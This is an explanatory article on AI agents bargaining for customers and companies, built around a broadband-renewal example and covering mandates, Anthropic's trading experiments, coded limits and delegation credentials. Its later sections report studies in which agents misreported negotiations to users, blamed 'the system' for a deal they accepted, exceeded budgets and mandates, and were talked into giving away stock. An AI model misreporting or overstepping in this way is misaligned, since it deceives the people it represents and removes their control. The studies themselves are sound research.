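# Negotiation between a customer's AI agent and a company's AI agent: trust, manipulation and what can go wrong

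## How two AI agents bargain for a customer and a company

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over several steps by exchanging messages and using tools such as payment or email. Companies have used agents for some time to answer customers' questions and settle complaints. In 2026 customers got their own agents, which can shop, dispute a charge or ask for a lower bill. One agent may now ask another for a better price while the people they act for read little or none of the conversation. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, and the agent on the other side is its counterpart. Both principals usually want a deal, but the customer wants a lower price and the company a higher one, so their agents negotiate.

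### Instructions and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. At each turn, the software gives the model its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model then writes either a message to the counterpart or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an account. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished or when the job reaches a limit on time or cost. The counterpart's messages therefore reach the model in the same stream of text as instructions from the customer or company it represents, which causes much of what can go wrong in these negotiations.

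Each agent gets its standing instructions in a system prompt, which it receives before the conversation and the counterpart cannot see. These instructions, along with anything the principal adds, set out the agent's mandate, meaning what the principal has authorised it to seek, accept, spend and disclose. A customer may write hers in one line, asking for a cheaper broadband bill and naming the most she would pay. The maker of the agent adds general rules, such as asking her before it spends money. A company has to include more: the refund policy, the discounts its agent may offer and to whom, the lowest price it may accept, and the cases that call for escalation, which means handing the decision to a person.

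Muse, a personal agent from Meta, illustrates the tools a customer's agent might have. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser in which it can fill out forms and "negotiate" for its user, for example to lower a bill. It can read and send email if the user allows this, and it can pay with a single-use card number. Meta says the model never sees the user's passwords or real card details. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything.

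On the other side, a broadband provider's agent would need to read the customer's account, look up current offers and change the price in the billing system. Meta also sells an agent for companies. Its Business Agent answers customers' questions, manages bookings and processes transactions inside WhatsApp, according to Guy Bate of the University of Auckland, writing in Inside Retail. A customer's Muse could therefore end up bargaining with a shop's agent that Meta also built.

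### The broadband renewal

Suppose a customer's broadband contract is about to run out, and the provider lists the renewal at $80 a month. The customer will pay at most $65, because above that she would rather go through the trouble of switching to a rival's similar service. The provider would rather lose her than charge less than $50. These limits are called reservation prices, the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept. The range between them, from $50 to $65, is the zone of agreement. The surplus is the total gain from a deal, which is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or $15 a month here.

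At any price *p* in the zone, the customer gains 65 − *p* and the company gains *p* − 50. The two gains always add up to $15, and the price only determines how that $15 is split.

| Monthly price | Customer gains | Company gains | Customer's share of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $52 | $13 | $2 | 87% |
| $57.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | 50% |
| $64 | $1 | $14 | 7% |

Over a twelve-month contract, the difference between the top and bottom rows is $144, which one side gains at the other's expense.

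The $80 list price is not part of this calculation, though it may well affect how people judge the result. At $64, the customer's agent can truthfully report that it saved her $16 a month, and she may be delighted, but she has received only $1 of the available $15. She cannot tell, because she does not know the provider's floor. Similarly, at $52 the provider's managers can see that the customer renewed, but not that she would have paid $13 more.

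The customer's reservation price can also be lower than the company's. If the customer's ceiling were $45, no price would leave both sides better off, and the agents should end the negotiation without a deal. An agent that treats every agreement as a success will wrongly try to reach one here.

Price is seldom the only term, and other terms can change the size of the surplus. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, an essay from the software company's AI research group, gives the example of a hotel room. The guest would pay more for the right to cancel, and the hotel cares most about filling beds in midweek, so both can gain if the hotel grants that right in return for a midweek stay. In the broadband case, suppose a two-year commitment is worth $4 a month to the provider and costs the customer the equivalent of $1. The provider's floor drops by $4 to $46, the customer's ceiling drops by $1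 to $64, and the surplus grows by $3 to $18.

### From opening message to payment

The customer's agent contacts the provider by web chat, by email or through an interface the provider has built for agents. It says whom it represents, gives the account number and asks for a lower renewal price.

Before discussing a price, the provider must find out whether the agent may speak for this customer and exactly which service it means. Tvrtko Stošić, a consultant at the contact-centre company Avaya, explains this in *When AI agents act on behalf of customers* (Stošić, 2026), using the closely related example of a request to cancel a line. The line may belong to a bundle with television or mobile service, in which case changing one price changes the others. There may also be a notice period, an unpaid charge or an engineer's visit already booked. The customer's one-sentence instruction to her agent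 covers none of this. An agent credential (a cryptographically signed statement of who operates an agent and whom it represents) would help the provider confirm the agent's authority, but according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, most businesses still have no reliable way to tell a customer's authorised agent from an impostor.

The provider's agent starts by quoting $80. The customer's agent mentions the rival and counters with $48. The provider's agent checks which discounts the account qualifies for and comes down to $70. That is above the customer's ceiling, so her agent refuses and proposes $54. The provider's agent then offers $62. Her agent could accept, since $62 is inside the zone of agreement and would satisfy its mandate, but it tries $57.50 instead, and the provider's agent accepts. The extra round saved the customer $4.50 a month, at the risk that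 the provider's agent would withdraw its offer or end the conversation. At every turn, each agent could accept the standing offer, make another, walk away, or ask its principal.

Acceptance depends on both agents using words in the same way. Salesforce's researchers point out that one company's agent may use "firm price" for a final figure while another's treats it as an opening bid, and that it can be unclear when the agents have moved from exploring options to making an agreement. A careful agent therefore restates all the terms before accepting: $57.50 a month for twelve months, the start date, the speed and equipment, and the price afterwards. The provider's agent then changes the billing record and sends a confirmation, and the customer's agent checks that the two match.

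For a renewal, the provider charges the card it already has. A new purchase needs a payment step, and companies have mostly kept a person involved in it. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, now lets an agent in the buyer's browser fill in the checkout and submit the order. According to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, Shopify requires the agent to first show the buyer the order and the total and get permission to place it. A saved payment approval does not count as permission.

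### Older arrangements that look similar

A company may use the same agent to answer a customer who types a request for a lower bill and one who sends an AI agent to ask, but the customer's agent doesn't get tired. Brad Birnbaum, an executive in customer-service technology, argues that people let many small claims go because the sum is not worth an evening on hold, and that an agent pursues them anyway. He compares thousands of agents testing the same ambiguous refund clause to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a computer system through sheer volume.

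But replacing the person with an agent also removes the person's common sense. Salesforce's researchers report from their tests that two models trained to be agreeable can end up endlessly agreeing with each other. The researchers call this echoing and illustrate it with an invented example about returning a pair of tight shoes. The customer's agent asks for a full refund, concedes that a 15% restocking fee sounds reasonable, and finally agrees that the customer should keep the shoes and pay 25%, which a human shopper would not do, however polite the chatbot was.

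In automated supplier negotiation, only one side is automated. Walmart has for several years used software from Pactum to negotiate terms such as payment periods and discounts with some of its suppliers, whose own staff read the proposals and decide how to reply. The buyer and supplier also generally know each other already.

Fixed-rule ordering software is older still. A warehouse system reorders when stock falls below a set level, and an auction site raises a bid step by step up to the bidder's maximum. No argument will move such a program past its limit, which is an advantage over a language model. But the program cannot respond to an offer its programmers did not foresee, such as a free router instead of a discount. Stošić writes that an agent differs because it can interpret what the customer intends and work within the boundaries the customer has set. The research firm Gartner uses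 the broader term "machine customer" for both kinds, including a car that books its own servicing.

### Personal agents arrive, and companies respond

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, at an average of $200 a purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta also plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions Muse brings them, so it would earn money from the companies its users' agents bargain with.

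Commentators often name Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released in beta on 11 August, alongside Muse. The two are only loosely comparable, since SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) offers "AI teammates" for office work such as sales outreach and marketing campaigns. These bots can sign in to websites and act there, so a user could send one to argue about a bill, but that is not the main use SpaceXAI advertises.

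Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on 20 September. Users who tried to shop there through Muse saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's conditions of use. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Amazon argued that outside agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, and it reportedly objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon also has a financial interest, because it earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, which an agent can bypass. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported in late November that the two companies were in talks and that they disagreed mainly over search results and advertising.

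Shopify, by contrast, shared eligible shops' products with Meta from the day Muse launched, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*. On 21 September, Meta announced that Muse would be able to pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's existing payment service. Google's and Microsoft's assistants have a similar arrangement, although some accounts describe this one as a checkout built specially for Muse.

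Walmart chose a middle course and let Muse in on 24 November through a gateway that Walmart controls. Customers can require their approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50 or $200, according to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*. Muse, as the customer's agent, can also question Sparky, Walmart's own shopping assistant. Sparky has the advantage in these exchanges because it decides which items to show and in what order, as a Walmart executive explains in Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*.

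Survey figures on demand need to be read with care. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March and reported in July that they were about three times as likely to use outside AI tools, such as ChatGPT, as a company's own chatbot when resolving a service issue. But in a September release, Gartner reported that only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, so the threefold figure suggests that roughly a fifth of customers use outside tools. Gartner also found that 58% of generative AI users had used it to complete a task on their behalf, rising to 74% among business customers. These figures cover any task, from booking a table to contesting a fee.

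There is less evidence of AI agents haggling than of them shopping. The Walmart and Shopify connections cover search, baskets and payment at the seller's price, so an agent sent to get a discount would still have to ask for it through customer service. Birnbaum writes that he has seen dozens of examples on social media, including agents that argue with an airline until it grants a credit, but he names no case. Kelly Slessor, who runs an AI company, gave a small but specific example in Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?* She said she had asked her assistant only to book a hair appointment, and it turned down a $76.50 extra without being told to. The better evidence so far on two agents bargaining over a price comes from experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded on behalf of real people.

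## Telling the agent what to want and what it may agree to

The broadband customer wants a lower bill and will pay at most $65 a month. Those two facts are enough to work out the surplus, but they make a poor mandate, because a broadband contract has several other terms and the provider's agent will propose some of them. Suppose she writes only this:

> Get my broadband bill down. Don't pay more than $65 a month.

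The provider's agent offers $55 a month for 24 months. Leaving early costs $240, and the contract renews automatically for another year at the $80 list price unless the customer gives notice. Her agent accepts because $55 is under her $65 limit and its instructions cover nothing else. Ten months later she moves house and cancels. She has paid $550, and the $240 fee brings her average cost to $79 a month, a dollar less than the list price. If she stays but forgets to give notice, she pays $15 a month above her limit for the third year.

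A better mandate is longer:

> Renew my broadband at the same speed for as little as you can. My limit is $65 a month, including equipment and fixed charges. I may move within a year, so I want to be able to leave without a fee, and I'd pay up to $3 a month extra for that. Don't agree to more than twelve months, or to automatic renewal for a new fixed term. Month to month afterwards is fine. You can mention the rival's offer and that I'm ready to switch. Don't tell them my limit or my plans. If you get $60 or less on these terms, accept. Show me anything between $60 and $65, and any offer with a term I haven't mentioned. If they won't come down to $65, stop and tell me, but don't cancel the service.

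The limit now covers equipment, so the provider's agent cannot meet it by moving $8 of the price into router rental. The $3 figure is useful because a ranking of preferences does not show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. An agent that knew only that price came first would choose $57 with a cancellation fee over $59 without one. With the $3 figure, it would choose the $59 offer, because the difference is only $2.

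An outright ban on long contracts is blunter, and a customer who expects to stay would lose the extra $3 a month of surplus that a two-year commitment can bring. The ban makes sense for this customer because she may move. The instruction not to cancel is meant to stop an agent that has threatened to switch from carrying out the threat.

### Finding out what the customer wants

Few people would write all that to save a few dollars a month, and many have never thought about cancellation fees. The agent can interview them instead. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the December 2025 experiment in which agents traded belongings for 69 employees, Claude asked each participant what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each agent, and nobody intervened once trading began.

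Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that most of the trades were sensible, but one participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned, presumably because nobody had told the agent that one was enough. Another participant had told the agent it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which that instruction allowed.

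Asking more questions in advance helps only with preferences that people already know they have. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, includes harder cases. A user may hold some preferences loosely and others firmly, and the agent has to find out which are which when it cannot satisfy them all. A user may want something unavailable, and the agent has to explain this and find an acceptable substitute. Users also discover some preferences only when the agent shows them a relevant fact, so direct questions will not reveal these.

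*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tested an agent that drew up schedules for simulated users. Through conversation, the agent reached an average score of 0.93 for meeting their preferences, up from 0.56 for the schedules they started with. When it had to work from a single request, it averaged only 0.75 and fully satisfied just 26.3% of users, even in a version designed to rule out users deliberately holding something back. The simulated users often did not state what mattered to them until they saw a concrete proposal.

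A broadband agent could therefore start by showing the customer two plausible deals, such as $55 for two years with a $240 exit fee and $60 for one year with no exit fee. The agent would probably learn about the move from her choice and her reason for it, whereas asking about her "priorities" would not reveal it.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) tested how well an agent can represent someone after a five-minute chat. Employees in six offices, 201 people according to the French technology site Clubic, each brought in a book to give away. They told Claude what they liked to read, then each sent an agent to pitch the book, haggle and swap with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

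Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with their agent's. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents agreed with their person about which book was better in 61% of them, or about 27. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agents still got the order wrong for nearly four pairs in ten.

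In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half the agents were told to be ruthless and half to cooperate so that everyone got a book they liked. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, scored 0.12 higher than those on the cheaper Haiku. Cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones.

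The instructions that Anthropic varied in its experiment concerned the agent's attitude towards others. They mattered little, but the experiment gives no reason to think that facts about the person matter as little. Clubic's conclusion that people gain more by choosing a powerful model than by taking care over their instructions is therefore too broad. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a similar result from Project Deal, where asking for a friendly or aggressive style barely mattered. Aggressive sellers did get more, but only because they opened at higher prices.

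Anthropic found that the trading itself went well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their participants. The two gains of 0.02 and 0.12 come from scores based on Claude's own ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent pursued what it believed its person wanted. If an agent trades a thriller for a history book because it ranks the history book higher, but its person would rather have had the thriller, the trade makes that person worse off. Better bargaining doesn't fix this, because a stronger negotiator would only complete the same mistaken trade more reliably.

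The broadband customer is in the same position. An agent that gets her a price of $57.50 a month instead of $62 saves her $36 over eight months. If the agent did not know that she might move and agreed to a $240 exit fee, she would lose far more than that by moving.

The report on Project Swap compares AI agents with people who represent others for a living. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. In a simple test, the agent could predict before negotiating which of several offers the customer would choose, and she could correct it.

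### The company's mandate

The provider has to write one set of instructions for every customer. Companies often leave their staff some discretion, with wording such as this:

> Offer loyal customers a reasonable discount if they are thinking of leaving, and compensate them fairly for outages.

A human employee fills the gaps in a policy with judgement and a sense of what colleagues would do. Birnbaum's warning about thousands of agents testing one ambiguous refund clause applies here. A customer's agent can ask what counts as loyal, announce every month that the customer is thinking of leaving, and report each two-minute interruption as an outage. It can also repeat a claim that was refused. If the provider's agent wrongly grants a doubtful claim one time in twenty, and treats each conversation as new, a customer's agent that asks twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.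 The customer's agent can do all this without lying, while following the customer's instructions and staying within the company's policy.

Some evidence shows how badly a loosely instructed agent can do, though it comes from people testing agents. Anthropic let Claude run a vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In *Project Vend*, an earlier trial in Anthropic's own office, staff had also tried to make the shop misbehave. Journalists amusing themselves are not typical customers, but a personal agent with no other task could be about as persistent.

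The provider can write a tighter version:

> A customer with two years' service may have one renewal discount in any twelve months, which may not take the price below $50. For an outage of more than four hours recorded in our network log, give one $5 credit. Check the account for earlier decisions on the same claim and apply them. Send everything else to a person.

This removes most of what a persistent agent could exploit, because the credit depends on the provider's log and a second request gets the same answer as the first. It also produces some bad refusals. A customer of ten years who lost service for three hours and fifty minutes during a job interview gets no credit under the rule, and may leave over it. The provider can make exceptions only if a person is available to decide on them, and each case sent to that person costs money. A company can reasonably accept some undeserved $5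 credits to avoid that expense if it limits how many one account can collect.

### When the agent should ask

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what users gain by staying involved in a negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some, the agent received its user's preferences in the prompt and acted alone. In others, it could consult a simulated user before and during the negotiation, and needed that user's consent to close a deal.

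Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. They made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and mostly conceded in smaller steps. When the agent consulted the user only at the start and the user then left everything to it, the gain was 7.0%, about half as much. There was no gain when the user was passive throughout. The initial consultation is therefore worthwhile for someone who wants to answer a few questions and then get on with her day.

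The benefit was largest in simple games about setting a price or splitting a sum. It disappeared in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. A broadband contract with a price, a length and an exit fee resembles both kinds of game, so the 13.7% figure may not apply to it.

Asking the customer for approval also takes time and attention. At Anthropic, where staff use agents heavily, 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A household has fewer agents than these office workers, but a customer who must approve every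 counteroffer might as well negotiate herself, and the provider's offer may lapse while she is in a meeting.

In principle, the agent should ask when the expected cost of misjudging its principal exceeds the cost of interrupting. Suppose the customer would pay $5 to avoid an interruption. If there is a one in ten chance that she would want the agent to hold out for another $2 off per month, the expected cost over a year is $2.40, and the agent should go ahead. If there is a one in ten chance that she will leave early and owe $240, the expected cost is $24, and it should ask. But the agent has to estimate those chances, and Project Swap suggests that it may overestimate how well it knows its principal. Fixed rules, such as asking about any exit fee or any contract over a year, are cruder but don't depend on that estimate.

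Spending limits are the most familiar trigger, and Walmart already offers them to Muse's users. They work well for one-off purchases such as a television. But a $200 limit on each payment would let through a $55 monthly contract that commits the customer to $1,320 over two years, so for subscriptions the limit should apply to the whole commitment. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes agents ranging from those that fill a basket and wait for an explicit yes to those that complete a chain of transactions alone. Rida recommends tightening the controls as the agent's freedom grows, by adding budgets, lists of approved services and a switch that stops the agent.

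Approval also protects the customer less than it appears to, because she usually relies on what her agent tells her. Pan and colleagues found that agents misreported the negotiation to their users in about 13% of runs, for instance by giving the wrong figure for the counterpart's offer. In one run, an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the counterpart's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Half the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 contained some misconduct towards the user, compared with 1.6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra. The misconduct did not improve the agents' results.

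Even an honest agent can steer the person meant to check it. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional data analysts. At four points in a task, the researchers tossed a coin to choose which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The agent was not allowed to mislead. The analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, so ordinary agents probably have less effect. Still, a request for approval should show the customer both her agent's recommendation and the provider's written offer, with the price, length and fees in full.

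### Anthropic's questions for lawyers

Human representatives have long faced these problems. Anthropic has gone to law firms for advice, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* gives the fullest account in English. Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment.

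One of its questions, according to The Insider, is how hard agents should press. Project Swap suggests that a considerate agent does only slightly worse for its user on average, but the participants were colleagues exchanging books. A customer may see no reason to be considerate to a broadband provider, and she would want to know if the developer had told her agent to be. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect, because a law firm would normally refuse to act for both sides of a negotiation, whereas both of these agents may run on Claude, under norms that one company wrote.

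Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", as one source put it. An agent will accept an invented deadline if it believes everything it is told, and will turn down a genuine offer of $57.50 if it believes nothing.

The user could also sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Realtid likens to a power of attorney. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, describes a further use, in which agents would check each other's mandates. These two uses need different documents, because the customer's instructions to her own agent must include the $65 she will pay, which the provider's agent must not see. The document she shows the provider should therefore cover only her agent's authority, for example that it may renew this account for up to twelve months. The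 document's legal force is a separate question. In April, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI that transacts for people "simply don't exist yet".

### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A signed mandate still has to reach the model, usually through the prompt. There the $65 limit is text that the model weighs along with everything else in its context, including forty messages from a counterpart arguing that $68 is a special case. The model usually keeps to the limit, but nothing guarantees it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) found agents going over budgets set in their prompts.

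A limit can also drop out of the prompt. When a conversation grows long, many systems save money by having the model replace the older part with a summary. Workloft, a small firm that builds agents, tested what happened to 22 rules when this was done. Workloft's *Ship's Log* (2026) reports that none survived word for word after the first round, and that where the model could not guess a rule, it confidently gave a wrong one. All 22 survived when the firm pinned them so that they would not be summarized. This was one company's informal test, but pinning the rules is easy.

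Models also change the meaning of instructions they still have. In one of Pan and colleagues' runs, the user called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to treat it as a minimum, but the agent told its counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable". Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17% of runs with an active user, compared with 3% without one, and doing so barely affected what they earned.

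A coded limit works outside the model. To accept an offer, the agent must fill in a form with the monthly price, contract length, renewal terms and exit fee. Ordinary software checks each entry against the customer's limits and sends the acceptance only if all of them pass. Even if the provider's agent persuades the model that $68 is reasonable, the software blocks the acceptance because the customer's limit is $65. On the company's side, the billing system can reject any price below $50.

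Such a check works only if the agent enters the correct terms. If the exit fee is in a linked document that the agent did not open, the agent may enter zero, and the acceptance will pass. A limit on the payment card avoids this problem, because the card issuer sees the actual charge, but it would not have stopped the 24-month contract at $55. A check on the final step also does not control what an agent promises beforehand. Pan and colleagues found agents proposing or accepting terms outside the agreed scope in about 1% of runs. A provider's agent could offer $45 in the chat and the billing system could then reject it, leaving the company with an angry customer who has the offer in writing. The company can prevent most of this by having its pricing system generate the offers and letting the agent choose among them, though the agent then cannot put together an unusual deal.

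Code cannot check whether a deal is fair or whether a customer deserves an exception, so instructions that depend on those judgments have to stay in the prompt or go to a person. For the renewal, the limits on price, length and exit fee can all go into code. An offer that breaks one of these limits should normally go to the customer to decide, since she might be happy to pay $66 if it came with a faster connection.

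## Checking who the other agent is and whom it speaks for

The provider receives only a message from an agent that claims to represent a certain account holder and asks for a lower renewal price. It never sees the customer's mandate. Before opening the account, the provider has to establish whether it is dealing with software or a person, who operates the software, which principal the agent represents, and what that principal has authorised. Companies often treat these questions as one check, but the answer to one can be true while the answer to another is false. For example, the agent may really be Muse, but its user may be someone who found the customer's old bill in the recycling.

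### What each mistake costs

A provider usually loses little by mistaking software for a person. An employee may spend twenty minutes replying to a program. But the provider can lose a sale if it blocks an agent that a real customer has sent. Forestell's *From bot to buyer* (2025) explains that shops' fraud systems often block such agents because shops have spent decades tuning them to catch behaviour that does not look human. The customer's agent can also mistake software for a person. It may ask for a supervisor, reach another AI agent, and take that agent's refusal as a person's final decision.

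A provider that does not know who operates an agent cannot tell a commercial assistant from a script trying out stolen passwords, and has nobody to contact when the agent misbehaves. Forestell, Visa's product chief, reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Those figures cover bots of every kind, so they don't show how many posed as a customer's agent, and Visa is promoting a remedy. For the customer, the main danger is a fake shop with a persuasive agent. A fraudster would offer the lowest price, and her agent may search for that price across dozens of shops she has never heard of.

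Mistaking whom an agent represents can be the most expensive error. If a stranger's agent convinces the provider that it represents the customer, it can change the email address on the account, reset the password and order phones in her name. It can also ask for money. If the provider sends the customer's $90 refund to the stranger's card, it still owes her $90. The customer can be tricked in the same way. An agent falsely claiming to represent her provider might offer a renewal at $52 and take the first payment, while her real contract continues at $80.

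An agent that represents the right person can still go beyond its mandate. A customer's agent sent only to collect a quote might accept a two-year contract, which the provider then has to unwind. The provider's agent may also promise the customer a price that nobody authorised it to offer.

Many agents bypass all these questions by signing in with the customer's password. The provider's system then treats the agent as the customer and lets it do anything she could, including cancelling the line. She can usually withdraw that access only by changing her password.

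### How delegation by credential works

Authenticated delegation gives the agent a limited permission of its own. It begins with a key pair, two linked numbers that the agent's software generates. The software keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs it. To sign a message, the software combines it with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to sign a different message. If someone changes $57.50 to $67.50 in the message before it arrives, the check fails.

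A key pair alone proves only that the same software sent two messages, so the next step ties the key to the customer. She signs in to the provider's website herself, and the site asks whether she wants to let this agent handle her renewal. When she approves, the provider's server signs an agent credential with these contents:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Its public key and the name of its operator |
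| Principal | The holder of this broadband account |
| Allowed | Read the current plan; negotiate and accept one renewal of up to twelve months |
| Not allowed | Cancel the service, change contact or payment details, receive refunds |
| Expiry | 48 hours after signing |
| Serial number | 5530 |

The two rows on what the agent may do are the credential's scope. Her $65 limit stays out of it.

The provider is a good choice to sign the credential because it already knows who holds the account. OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their calendar without sharing their password, works roughly this way. The agent's maker could sign instead, but the provider would then have to trust the maker's check on its users and match each user to the right account. A shop that has never dealt with the customer has no account for them, so it needs an outside signer.

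When the agent opens the negotiation, the provider sends it a random number. The agent returns the number with its credential and request, and signs the whole message. The provider's software then checks that:

1. the provider's own signature on the credential is valid;
2. the agent's signature fits the public key in the credential;
3. the random number is the one it just sent, so nobody is replaying an old message;
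4. the credential has not expired, and the customer has not cancelled it;
5. the request falls within the scope.

The software accepts a request to renew for 12 months at $57.50. If the agent asks for 24 months, the software refuses and asks the customer to approve the change herself. A thief who copies the credential can't use it without the private key. Like the price limits, these checks should run in ordinary code, which sends only the result to the provider's language model.

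If the customer changes her mind, she cancels the credential on the provider's website, and the provider adds number 5530 to a list of revoked credentials. This is easy when the same company signs and checks the credential. A credential that many shops accept is harder to revoke, because every shop has to look up the list. *Threat Model*, a security guide for people who build agents, points out that there is often no standard way to revoke an agent's access short of replacing the API key, the password that programs use. Short expiry times limit the damage, since a thief who obtains both the credential and the private key can use them for two days at most. But two days may be too short if the negotiation has to wait for a manager to return on Monday.

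The customer's agent has to check the provider as well. It should start from the web address on her bill, never from a link in an unexpected email. The site's security certificate confirms that the connection goes to the owner of that address, but a fraudster can get a valid certificate for an address that differs by one letter. The provider can also sign its offers, so that her agent can prove what the provider offered and when.

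### The schemes available in late 2026

Most existing schemes come from the payments industry or from websites' defences against bots, and suit a purchase better than a negotiation. Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, writes that today's payment systems are designed for a person to be present at the checkout and offer little support for delegating authority to software.

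Web Bot Auth is the most basic of these methods. An agent's operator publishes its public keys and signs the agent's web requests, and websites use the keys to check the signatures. Previously, a site had to rely on the "user-agent string", a line of text in which a program names itself. Any program can fake this string. Web Bot Auth identifies the operator but gives no information about the customer.

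Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this method and adds a directory of the agents Visa has approved, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop rebuilds a string of text from details of the request and uses the agent's public key to verify the signature. The agent can also pass on its purpose, information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer, and payment details. The shop can therefore learn a good deal about the agent and its customer, but an agent's statement that it wants to buy a router is weaker evidence than the customer's signature on an order for one.

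Mastercard's Agent Pay programme gives agents network tokens, which stand in for the real card number, connect the agent to a cardholder and leave a record of each payment. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, a record of what the customer meant to buy and what she authorised, and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance's standards work, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports.

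Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes furthest in proving what the customer agreed to. Google has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance and added support for purchases with no person present. Suppose a customer wants a new router for at most $120. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, she reviews her conditions on a screen that no language model controls and signs them. The signed documents are called "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both include her agent's public key. The agent finds a router at $104, and the shop signs the exact order. The agent then signs a final pair of mandates tied to that order by a hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the order changes. The shop checks the order against her conditions, and the company holding her card details checks the payment.

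AP2's design blocks several obvious frauds. A thief cannot attach a stolen payment mandate to a different basket, because the hash would not match. The agent also may not reuse the customer's permission for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. It must show each party only the conditions that party needs for its check, so the shop need not see a $120 limit in the payment mandate. The specification recommends the shortest workable expiry but describes no way for the customer to revoke a mandate early. It also does not cover the conversation before the order, where any haggling would happen.

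The Agent2Agent protocol, also from Google, lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. Each agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file listing what it can do and how others should sign in. An attacker could alter the card, so Tyk's *A2A security* recommends that operators sign it. The signature helps a customer's agent confirm that it has reached the provider's real agent. But Agent2Agent does not require any particular method of proving identity or permission, according to AuthZed's *Agentic AI is not secure*, so one company using it can check credentials carefully while another accepts anyone. The *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) would add explicit consent from the user and short-lived permissions for specific tasks.

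| Scheme | Software or person? | Who operates it? | Whom does it represent? | What may it do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web Bot Auth | Software, if it signs | Yes | No | No |
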